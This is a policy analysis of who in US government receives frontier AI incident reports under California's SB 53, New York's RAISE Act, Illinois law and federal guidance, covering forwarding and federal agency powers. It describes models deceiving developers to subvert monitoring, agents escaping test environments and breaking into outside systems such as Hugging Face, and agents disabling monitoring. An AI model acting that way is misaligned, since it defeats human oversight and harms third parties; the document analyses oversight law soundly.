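# Who in the United States Government Receives Frontier AI Incident Reports

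## What must frontier AI developers report today, and to whom?

Frontier AI developers are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since January 2026, California has required them to report certain serious incidents involving their models to a state office. New York will do the same from 1 January 2027, and Illinois has passed a similar law. No federal statute names a body that must receive such reports.

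However, the federal government holds most of the powers that would matter after a serious incident. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates computer intrusions that cross state or national borders. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, warns operators of power grids, pipelines and hospitals. Regulators of industries such as banking and aviation can compel the firms they supervise to hand over records. State offices have narrower authority, and little of it extends beyond their borders. Unless someone's life is in immediate danger, a developer can comply with California's reporting rule by filing one report with the state. The agencies best able to act on that report may therefore learn of the incident late or not at all.

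Intakes, duties, powers and forwarding are easy to confuse. An intake is a place to send reports, such as a web form or a named official. A duty is a legal obligation to send them, usually with a deadline and a penalty. A power is legal authority to act on a report, for instance by searching premises or ordering a company to switch a model off. Forwarding is when an office that receives a report passes it to another agency. The law may require forwarding or merely permit it.

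A channel for receiving reports, a duty to report and the power to act on reports can each exist without the others. A federal agency could start accepting AI incident reports without any company being required to send them. California has a channel and a duty, but the agency that receives the reports has very little power to act on them. State law lets the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) collect and review reports, but gives it no authority to inspect a developer, suspend a model or order a repair. Cal OES may forward a report to the federal government but need not. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory agency of the Commerce Department, held a workshop on these distinctions in May 2026. The workshop slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), describe reporting as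 a one-way formal notice from industry to an authority after the event, and response as the real-time work of containing the damage. One pitfall they list is assuming that a reporting mandate can replace the capacity to respond.

### California's SB 53

California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI legislation, contains its text. The act defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, the basic calculations a chip performs. The count includes later fine-tuning and other modifications, so a company can exceed the threshold by continuing to improve a model it already has. A large frontier developer is one that, together with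 its affiliates, also had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Every frontier developer must report incidents, regardless of its size or whether it has released anything to the public.

The duty covers four kinds of event, which the act groups under the name critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without authorisation, or alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results. Weights are the numerical parameters that training adjusts, and whoever holds them can run the model.
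- A catastrophic risk, in the act's own sense of the term, materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to draw it out, and must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk.

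Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's building, storage, use or release of a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evade the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government and harm from information that people could readily find elsewhere. A fall in a company's share value does not count as lost property.

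Except for deception, an event counts as a critical safety incident only if harm has already happened. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a leading model, the developer would not have to file an incident report with California unless death, injury or a catastrophe followed. Nor would it have to file one if an AI agent (a model that takes actions on its own to pursue a goal) broke into another company's servers and caused $200 million in losses, unless the agent had also deceived its developer in the way the act describes. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California took the view in 2026 that a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI's agents did not meet the threshold.

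Deception can trigger a report before anyone is harmed. The act excludes only deception during evaluations designed to provoke it, so a model that misled its developer during a test of programming skill could still fall under the act. The last condition is difficult to apply because the developer must make the initial decision about whether the behaviour demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. The act does not define "loss of control" or "deceptive techniques".

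Under SB 53, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must disclose the incident within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, which can be any law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction. Depending on the danger, a developer might call the FBI, a county sheriff or a public health department. This is the only incident report required by SB 53 that could go straight to a federal agency. The 24-hour rule applies only if the event already qualifies as a critical safety incident, and an agent that seems likely to injure someone but has not yet done so may not meet that test.

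Under the act, a report gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident arose from the developer's internal use of the model. A developer that learns more afterwards may amend its report but does not have to. Members of the public can use the same reporting system, which Cal OES runs through the California Cybersecurity Integration Center. The Governor of California (2026) described the centre in August as the state's hub for cyber threat intelligence. The centre's web page, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, offers a portal for confidential submissions. Cal OES must review reports from developers and may review those from the public. The act also encourages, but does not require, developers to report incidents with models below the computing threshold.

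Large frontier developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and communicates in writing. Developers can use a model internally, to write code or run experiments, before releasing it or without ever releasing it, and the act requires public transparency reports only on release. Because the summaries cover risks, a developer must file them even if it has had no incidents. Cal OES must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know.

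Employees can also disclose information, and for their disclosures the act does mention the federal government as a direct recipient. A frontier developer may not prevent staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents from disclosing certain information to the state Attorney General or a federal authority, or retaliate against them for doing so. The protection covers information that an employee has reasonable cause to believe shows a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. It can therefore cover dangers that have not yet hurt anyone, which most of the company's own reporting duty does not. However, employees are not required to disclose anything.

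Only the Attorney General can enforce the act, by suing for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Violations include failing to report an incident and making certain false statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. A company that crosses the computing threshold with revenues of $400 million must also report within 15 days, but the act sets no fine if it fails to do so. The clause also covers a large developer that fails to comply with its own published safety framework, which must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. As written, the clause could therefore expose a large developer to a California penalty if it voluntarily promised in its framework to notify a federal agency of lesser events and then broke that promise.

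### New York's RAISE Act, and how it differs

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment bringing it closer to California's SB 53 on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as SB 53 and lists the same four kinds of critical safety incident in nearly identical words, so an event that isn't reportable in California generally won't be reportable in New York either. The two laws differ in who receives reports, how quickly they are due, and what authority the recipient has. New York's reports will go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates the state's banks and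 insurers.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Cal OES | New office within DFS |
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| What starts the clock | Discovery of the incident | A determination that an incident occurred, or facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one did |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority |
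| Timing of internal-use risk summaries | Every three months, or a schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or a schedule the developer requests and the office accepts |
| Maximum penalty (large developers only) | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Annual report on incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |

New York's rule on when the 72 hours begin may matter as much as the shorter deadline. Suppose engineers find logs on a Monday morning that strongly suggest a critical safety incident, and the company's internal inquiry takes three weeks to confirm it. Under the New York act, the report is due on Thursday, because the engineers had enough facts on Monday to reasonably believe an incident had occurred. SB 53 refers only to "discovering" an incident and does not define the word, so a developer in California could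 argue that it discovered the incident when the inquiry ended. *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, the sponsor's account published by the New York State Senate, lists the reasonable-belief rule among the act's main additions to the California model.

The NIST workshop slides advise against reporting timelines that leave no room for thorough analysis. After three days, a developer may not know why its model behaved as it did, or even whether the model was the cause. New York softens the problem by letting developers amend a first report, but amendment is optional, as in California, so the office may be left with an early and partial account. The office could remedy this by rule, since the act authorises it to write rules and lists information about the period after an incident among the extra reporting requirements it may consider. SB 53 gives Cal OES no comparable general power.

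New York will also have more information about the companies it deals with. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file with the office. The statement identifies the company's main owners and gives three contacts, the first of whom must answer inquiries from the office or other governmental bodies. California law provides no such list for an emergency manager who receives an unclear report. Large developers in New York share the office's running costs, and one that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. The New York act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at accredited universities there.

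Wiley reads New York's 24-hour duty as an addition to the 72-hour duty, so a developer that has called the police must still report to the office. The same reading presumably applies to California's SB 53, which uses the same construction, although the act does not say so explicitly.

Both acts also provide for a federal reporting rule, though none exists yet. Either state's office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter, and a developer can then declare that it will meet the state duty by following the federal standards. In California, the federal document need not require any report to the state, so Cal OES could end up without a copy. New York requires developers that take this option to send its office each report when they send it to federal authorities. Even voluntary federal guidance,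 once designated, would bind a developer that had chosen to follow it, because failing to meet its standards would violate state law.

Illinois adds a third set of recipients. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, and most of its provisions take effect on 1 January 2027, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). According to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general within 72 hours, and to a suitable public safety authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From 2027, a single serious incident could therefore require a company to notify four state offices on two different timetables, but no federal agency.

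### Control incidents, cybersecurity incidents and near-misses

In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary guidance for organisations that train and test advanced AI agents. It recommends notifying the government of incidents as a good practice but does not legally require it. NIST's contribution came from its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which by then had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI.

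The guidance's central concept is the control incident, an event in which one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator has imposed to limit the task or maintain human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. If a criminal hides commands in a web page and an agent obeys them, the guidance treats the agent's actions as instructed and does not regard them as the primary cause of a control incident. A control incident need not affect anyone outside the company.

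The guidance distinguishes control incidents from cybersecurity incidents by the AI's role in the harm. The AI system is the source of the harm in a control incident, while an information system, or the information in it, is the target in a cybersecurity incident. Federal law defines a cybersecurity incident as an occurrence that jeopardises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or an information system, or that violates or threatens to violate law or security policy. One event can be both. If an agent leaves its test environment and breaks into a stranger's server, its developer has a control incident and the server's owner has a cybersecurity incident. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment, or moves a robot arm without permission, causes a control incident that may not involve a breach of any computer system. A thief who steals model weights causes a cybersecurity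 incident in which no AI misbehaved.

The distinction affects who hears about an event. Federal reporting arrangements developed around cybersecurity and the victims of intrusions, but in a control incident the company whose system did the damage usually knows the most. Neither category matches the state laws. If an agent escapes a test and reads a stranger's files, the event clearly meets the federal definition of a control incident, but it is not a critical safety incident in California or New York if it causes no injury or billion-dollar loss and involves no qualifying deception. The state laws impose a duty to report but cover far fewer events than the federal definition, which carries no such duty.

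A near-miss is an event that did not become an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. For example, an AI agent might find a working password for an outside system and try to use it, only for a firewall to block the connection. According to the guidance, near-misses are useful because they can reveal gaps in controls before anyone is harmed. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires companies to report near-misses as such, and only the deception part of the state definitions comes close. The federal statutory definition of a cybersecurity incident is broader. It includes events that "imminently" jeopardise a system, so an almost-successful hack can count as an incident.

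### What is known about the reports California has received

The public can learn very little about the incident reports that Cal OES receives. Its portal page gives no count of them, and no official total for 2026 appears to be public. The reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so a journalist or a federal official cannot obtain them by an ordinary records request. The exemption also covers the summaries of internal-use risk and the accounts that employees submit. The Legislature justified the exemption by saying that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

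The first official figures should come from an annual report that Cal OES must send to the Legislature and the Governor. This duty begins on 1 January 2027, but the first report may appear later. The report will contain only anonymised, aggregated information about incidents that Cal OES has reviewed, so it need not cover public reports that the agency chose not to review. It must also omit anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Because the thresholds are so high, the number of incidents may be tiny. A small number would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that few qualifying incidents occurred or that developers judged borderline events to fall outside the definition. The Attorney General must also publish an annual report on whistleblower disclosures by employees, which is likewise anonymised and aggregated.

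It is also unclear how Cal OES sorts the reports it receives. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study of how to put SB 53 into practice, lists the triage of incident information among the design choices California still has to make. It also argues that the state will need to ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches government. SB 53 requires reports to include a date, a reason and a plain statement. Cal OES can use these to ask follow-up questions, but the statute gives it no right to answers.

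Pressure to widen the reporting duty grew in the second half of 2026. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it after its own models breached Hugging Face (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The recommendations that followed on 18 November propose broader incident reporting and state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, which would give California some of the power its present intake lacks. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), which announced the recommendations, cites "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped testing environments and exploited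 weaknesses on outside platforms.

John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. That argument supports a reporting duty but gives less guidance on how serious an event should be before the duty applies. SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. This requirement does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident.

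## Can California and New York pass a report on to federal agencies?

Both states may pass an incident report to a federal agency, but neither has to. If a developer reports only to a state office, the FBI and CISA will see that report only if a state official decides to send it on.

### What the forwarding clauses allow

In California, Cal OES receives the reports, and either it or the state Attorney General "may transmit" them to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. This power comes from the reporting section of SB 53, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces. In New York, New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the official text of the RAISE Act's reporting section, allows the new office within DFS to transmit reports to "other governmental entities" at its discretion.

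| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Cal OES or the Attorney General | The DFS office |
| What they may forward | Incident reports and employees' disclosures | Incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk |
| What they must consider | Risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security | Whether to send the report to the state attorney general |
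| What they may consider | Anything else relevant | The same four risks, plus severity, continuing danger, legal obligations, the need to coordinate with other agencies and the availability of information |
| Duty to forward to a federal agency | None | None |
| Deadline for forwarding | None | None |
| Named federal agency | None | None |

California's list leans towards caution about sending reports. Officials must "strongly consider" four kinds of risk "when transmitting reports", which most naturally means the harm that sending a report could do. The statute does not require them to consider the harm of withholding it. An official could still reason that withholding a report of stolen weights would endanger national security, but would have to supply that argument. New York's examples mostly favour sending reports, since a severe incident with continuing danger calls for coordination.

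The two states also differ in what they can send. California's clause does not mention the summaries of internal-use risk that large developers file, and it is unclear whether SB 53's need-to-know rule would let federal officials see them. New York's clause expressly covers the summaries, so a federal agency could learn from New York about a risk that has not yet caused an incident.

An official who decides to forward a report must still choose among the FBI, CISA, NIST, the NSA and the regulators of particular industries. Neither statute gives guidance on that choice or requires the state to warn the developer or get its consent. The states' annual reports on incidents need not include the number of reports forwarded, so a state office could legally forward none without the public noticing.

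New York's original act would have placed reports closer to the security agencies. Under that text, also available on Counsel Stack, developers would have reported to the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. The 2026 amendments had them report instead to a financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services (DFS). DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's analysis, does describe DFS as having been at the forefront of cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade. DFS could probably also set its own deadline for forwarding reports through its rule-making power.

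### What protects a report in federal hands

Both states exempt incident reports from their own public-records laws, and New York extends the exemption to any report that its office sends to another government body. But once the FBI or CISA holds a copy, the federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) governs that copy instead of state law. Under FOIA, anyone can request federal records, and an agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies.

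Several Freedom of Information Act exemptions could cover an AI incident report. They protect classified information, trade secrets and confidential commercial information, some law enforcement records, and information shielded by another federal statute, though not by a state one. During an FBI investigation into a theft of model weights, the law enforcement exemption would probably cover most of the file. Protection for commercial information is less certain. In Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media (2019), the Supreme Court held that such information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A developer that files with Cal OES has California's assurance, but it is unclear whether that assurance still counts after Cal OES sends a copy to a federal agency.

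CISA's Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) programme offers firmer protection. Under the regulations in eCFR's *Protected Critical Infrastructure Information* (2006), qualifying information is exempt from FOIA and from state and local records laws. Nobody may use it in a civil lawsuit without the submitter's written consent, and agencies may not use it for unrelated regulatory purposes. A federal employee who knowingly discloses it without authority faces dismissal and up to a year in prison. Criminal investigators can still use it if a federal law enforcement official coordinates the disclosure. CISA can also use it to warn other companies if the warning does not identify the source.

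A state government may submit information to the programme, so Cal OES or DFS could use it. The state would have to:

- send the report to the PCII office within CISA, or to an official whom that office has designated;
- attach a statement that it expects protection under the governing statute;
- sign a certification that the information is not customarily public.

A report that a state official emails directly to an FBI agent gets none of this protection. The programme accepts only voluntary submissions, but under its regulations a submission is voluntary if the Department of Homeland Security did not compel it. A report that state law required a developer to file could therefore qualify.

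The condition on subject matter is harder to meet. The information must concern the security of critical infrastructure or of the systems it depends on. Critical infrastructure means systems so vital that their loss would debilitate national security, the economy or public health. A report that thieves had used a stolen model to attack a hospital network would probably qualify. A report that a model had deceived its developer in a way that raised catastrophic risk might not, because neither the model nor the developer's computers are clearly critical infrastructure.

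The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, not to be confused with the agency CISA, protects companies and governments that share information about cyber threats. CISA's *Non-Federal Entity Guidance* (2024) confirms that the act covers state governments. The statutory text in GovInfo's *Title 6—Domestic Security* requires agencies to withhold qualifying information from FOIA requesters, with no discretion to release it. Sharing does not waive trade secret protection. Federal agencies may use the information only for listed purposes, which include cybersecurity, preventing a specific threat of death or serious economic harm, and prosecuting espionage. They may not use it to regulate a company's lawful activities, except in rules aimed specifically at cybersecurity threats.

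However, these protections cover only "cyber threat indicators and defensive measures". Broadly, an indicator is information that identifies or describes a threat to a computer system, such as the internet addresses an intruder used. A defensive measure is a way to detect or block such a threat. In a report of stolen weights, the technical traces of the break-in would qualify. A developer's explanation of how it trained a model that later evaded monitoring probably would not.

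The 2015 Act may also be about to lapse. Its long-term authority expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since extended it through short-term funding bills, with at least one gap. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the latest bill moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026. Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, has blocked a longer renewal. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that he wants an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (Geller, 2026) reports that in early November about three dozen business groups urged Congress to renew the law for another ten years before it expired.

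Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, told Roll Call that the act's definitions could cover much of what AI requires. But Daniel wanted Congress to add terms such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Daniel had seen little change in how much existing participants share, though the uncertainty may have put off new ones. It may also deter a state office that has never forwarded an AI report.

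CIRCIA also exempts reports that companies make to CISA under it, including voluntary ones, from FOIA and state records laws, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 6—Domestic Security*. It is doubtful whether a state's copy of a developer's report counts as a report the developer made to CISA.

To get the most protection, a state might have to split a report. It could send the intruders' addresses through the channel the 2015 Act created, send the account of harm to infrastructure to the PCII office, and refer the suspected crime to the FBI. That would be a lot of legal work for an emergency office in the first days of an incident.

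### The routes states already use

Cal OES receives AI reports through an organisation that already works with federal agencies. State law makes the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security members of the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, alongside the state Attorney General's office and the Highway Patrol, according to FindLaw. The centre's duties include coordinating information sharing with federal agencies, according to Public.Law's *Government Code section 8586.5*. An FBI representative there could in principle hear of an AI incident within hours. But membership alone does not entitle the FBI to read the reports. Cal OES would presumably still have to consider the listed risks and decide to transmit one.

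Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a state to agree on a procedure with federal agencies for handling AI reports. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the web page that leads to the reporting portal, explains how to submit a report but does not mention sending one to a federal agency. It also offers California's public bodies free membership in the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, through which state and local governments exchange cyber threat information. The center is useful for spreading warnings but poorly suited to sharing a confidential report about one company.

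California has recently tied the Integration Center's work more closely to federal law. AB 979, an act on AI and cybersecurity, amended the centre's founding statute and recites the protections that the 2015 Act gives to information shared with states (LegiScan, *CA AB979*). Legislators therefore seem to have expected the centre to rely on these protections, which Congress has lately renewed only for short periods.

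The states could also pass a report on through fusion centres, which state and local governments run to pool intelligence from police and other agencies and exchange it with the federal government. California's state-level fusion centre, the State Threat Assessment Center, is also a member of the Integration Center. In New York the State Police run the equivalent, so DFS would have to bring a report to another agency before it entered that system. Fusion centres developed to deal with terrorism and crime, so their staff would know how to handle a report that a foreign intelligence service had stolen something valuable, but they would have less experience with a report that a model had disabled its own monitoring.

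A state official can also telephone an FBI field office. This needs no new protocol, and the 2015 Act expressly provides that the federal process for receiving threat indicators does not restrict lawful reporting of suspected crimes. The route works best when the report describes a crime, such as the theft of model weights. An AI agent's unexpected behaviour on its developer's own computers may not be a crime.

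SB 53 protects certain employees who bypass the state and report a catastrophic risk directly to a federal authority. However, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, notes that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. Employees may have more success calling the California Attorney General's general whistleblower hotline, because state law directs the Attorney General to refer those calls to the appropriate government authority. No such requirement applies to developers' incident reports.

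### An example: stolen weights and people harmed

Suppose a large frontier developer operating in California and New York discovers in March 2027 that a foreign intelligence service has copied the weights of its best model. A week later, it learns that the thieves used the model in an attack on a hospital network that killed patients. The attack is over and nobody is in immediate danger. The company tells no one until the law requires it.

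| Date | What happens | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 March | Engineers confirm the theft | Nothing in either state |
| Monday 8 March, 9 a.m. | The company receives good evidence linking the deaths to the stolen model | New York's 72 hours begin |
| Thursday 11 March, 9 a.m. | | Report due at DFS |
| Monday 22 March | The company's inquiry confirms the link | |
| Tuesday 23 March | | Report due at Cal OES, if the company "discovered" the incident on 8 March |
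| Tuesday 6 April | | Report due at Cal OES, if discovery came only with confirmation on 22 March |
| No date | | The FBI receives a report |

During the first week the company owes neither state an incident report, because it does not yet know that the theft has hurt anyone. Amendments to SB 53 narrowed some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Even after 8 March, the company might argue that the attackers' later choices, rather than the theft, caused the deaths. New York's reasonable-belief rule makes it harder to justify a delay by citing uncertain facts, but it does not settle whether the theft caused the deaths.

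New York could therefore know of the theft 12 days before California, and possibly 26. For DFS to alert the FBI, someone there has to open the report, recognise that it describes an attack by a foreign state, decide to forward it and choose a recipient. DFS must review the report, but the act sets no deadline. If DFS did all this on 11 March, the FBI would hear of the theft ten days after the engineers did. By then the intruders might have deleted traces of their access or moved the weights to other computers, and other developers with the same weakness would have had no federal warning. If DFS did nothing, the FBI might depend on Cal OES, whose staff would face the same choice in late March or April.

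If the company discovered on 8 March that a second hospital was about to suffer the same attack, however, it would have to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The FBI is the obvious choice for a foreign cyberattack, but the company might call the local police, who could then spend hours working out whom to tell.

Most companies in this position would probably call the FBI themselves on 1 March, because they would want help and would have little to gain from keeping quiet about a crime committed against them. The legal timetable matters most when a company fears embarrassment, lawsuits or losing a contract. It also matters when the company is less clearly a victim, for instance when its own agent caused the harm.

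### Should forwarding be automatic?

One argument for letting officials decide whether to forward reports is that the reports may contain sensitive information. A full account of how thieves copied model weights is nearly a set of instructions for repeating the theft. Each additional copy of a report creates another opportunity to steal it, and federal agencies lose data too. In October 2026, Nextgov reported a leak of contact details and sensitive job information about Homeland Security staff. Reports may also contain trade secrets. California can forward employees' disclosures as well, and a detailed one may identify the employee even without a name.

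Both laws require only a bare account of an incident, and companies largely decide whether to share more, so trust between developers and state offices matters. If every report went to federal prosecutors and regulators, a company's lawyers might cut its reports to the legal minimum, and the state would lose details it might otherwise have received. State officials may also hesitate to send reports to an administration that, as DWT notes, has directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws.

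The case for automatic forwarding is that it is faster and that federal agencies are better placed than state officials to judge reports. An emergency manager in Sacramento cannot know whether an intrusion matches one that the NSA is already tracking, and so cannot tell how urgent a report is. A fixed rule would also spare officials from defending each decision to forward a report. State health departments routinely send case data to the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention without a separate decision for each patient. Few incidents are likely to qualify, so automatic forwarding probably would not overwhelm federal agencies, which is the usual objection to automatic reporting.

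The 2015 Act shows how automatic sharing can include safeguards. When a company or state sends a threat indicator through the Homeland Security channel, the department must automatically pass it to all the appropriate federal agencies. Controls can delay or alter the information only if the heads of those agencies have unanimously agreed to them and the controls apply equally to every agency. Officials settle the privacy and security questions in advance instead of during each emergency.

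States could apply the same approach to a narrow class of reports by sending those about deaths or suspected foreign involvement to the FBI and CISA within a day, with technical details about the model removed. The objections about trust and trade secrets are weakest here, because the company is often the victim of a crime and the FBI needs little of its proprietary information to begin work. They are stronger for reports of deceptive models and for employees' disclosures, where case-by-case judgement seems worth keeping.

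New York could probably adopt such a rule without new legislation, because DFS can make regulations and the state's forwarding clause is permissive. California would have more difficulty because SB 53 requires its officials to strongly consider the risks when they transmit a report, so forwarding one without human review might breach the law. Cal OES could instead assign someone to make that assessment within hours of a report's arrival, and agree beforehand with the FBI and CISA on who would receive it.

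## Which federal agencies could act on a report?

Several federal agencies could act on a report about a frontier AI incident, but most have no legal right to receive one. Their powers come from laws on crime, trade, consumer protection and particular industries, nearly all of which predate frontier AI. An agency's authority therefore usually depends on whether someone may have committed a crime, whose computers were affected, or whether the model was part of a regulated product such as a medical device, and rarely on how dangerous the model is.

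### The FBI, CISA and the NSA

CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), a draft for public comment, describes how a 2016 presidential directive divides the federal response to cyberattacks among several agencies. The Justice Department and the FBI lead in identifying and pursuing the attackers. CISA leads in helping victims protect their systems, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence coordinates intelligence support. The plan is voluntary for companies, so it does not require them to report.

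The directive's definition of a cyber incident, like the statutory one, covers threats to computer systems and their data regardless of who causes them. It therefore includes a break-in that an AI agent carries out without being instructed to, but not a terrorist's use of a chatbot to learn how to grow a pathogen, because that puts no computer at risk.

The FBI has the strongest powers to collect evidence. Its agents can search a developer's offices and seize its logs with a judge's warrant, and federal prosecutors can use a grand jury subpoena to demand records and testimony. The FBI can begin an investigation without a report from the developer if a tip from a victim or a state official suggests a federal crime or a threat to national security. Stealing model weights would fall under the laws against economic espionage and trade secret theft.

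The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, fits control incidents less well, because its offences generally require a person to have acted intentionally or knowingly. The US Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) notes that OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in July 2026 without being instructed to. The FBI can investigate such an intrusion, since at first it cannot know whether a person was behind it. If investigators conclude that nobody intended the break-in, prosecutors may have no one to charge, and the legal basis for warrants and subpoenas weakens.

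No general federal law requires a company to report a crime to the FBI. Concealing a felony is an offence, but courts have required some active step to hide it beyond staying silent. A developer that notices foreign state hackers using its model can therefore close their accounts without telling anyone, though it may not lie to agents who later ask about it.

CISA can send specialists to a victim that wants them, analyse malicious code and warn other possible targets, but it does not prosecute anyone. According to PolicyRisk, the Secretary of Homeland Security can declare a "significant incident" after a severe attack or when one is imminent, which lets CISA coordinate help across agencies and draw on a dedicated fund. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that only federal civilian agencies must currently report incidents to CISA.

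Anyone else may report voluntarily. *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an online form that a company can submit without signing in. Completing it takes an estimated 30 minutes, including the time to gather information. Since November 2026 the form has asked whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat. A developer could use it to report an agent's break-in, but these categories do not distinguish an agent that acted on its own from a human attacker.

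The NSA collects foreign intelligence and helps protect military and classified networks. It has no power to search a developer's premises or order a model offline, and no general rule requires developers to report incidents to it. It could still use a report about state-backed hackers, because its analysts could compare the attackers' methods with intelligence gathered abroad.

Some developers must report certain incidents to the Defense Department under their contracts. A standard clause requires defense contractors to protect sensitive unclassified information and to report cyber incidents affecting it, or the systems that hold it, within 72 hours of discovery. *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026) reports that similar rules for federal contractors more widely, also with a 72-hour deadline, were nearing completion in October 2026. These duties depend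 on where the government's information is held, so a developer that lost its model weights from a separate research network with no government data on it might not have to report the loss under its contract.

### CIRCIA, a reporting law still waiting for its final rule

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) will create a much broader duty to report to CISA. Congress passed it in March 2022, after intruders entered federal networks through SolarWinds software and a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the East Coast. Before then, the government had relied mainly on companies to cooperate voluntarily (SC Media, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*, 2026).

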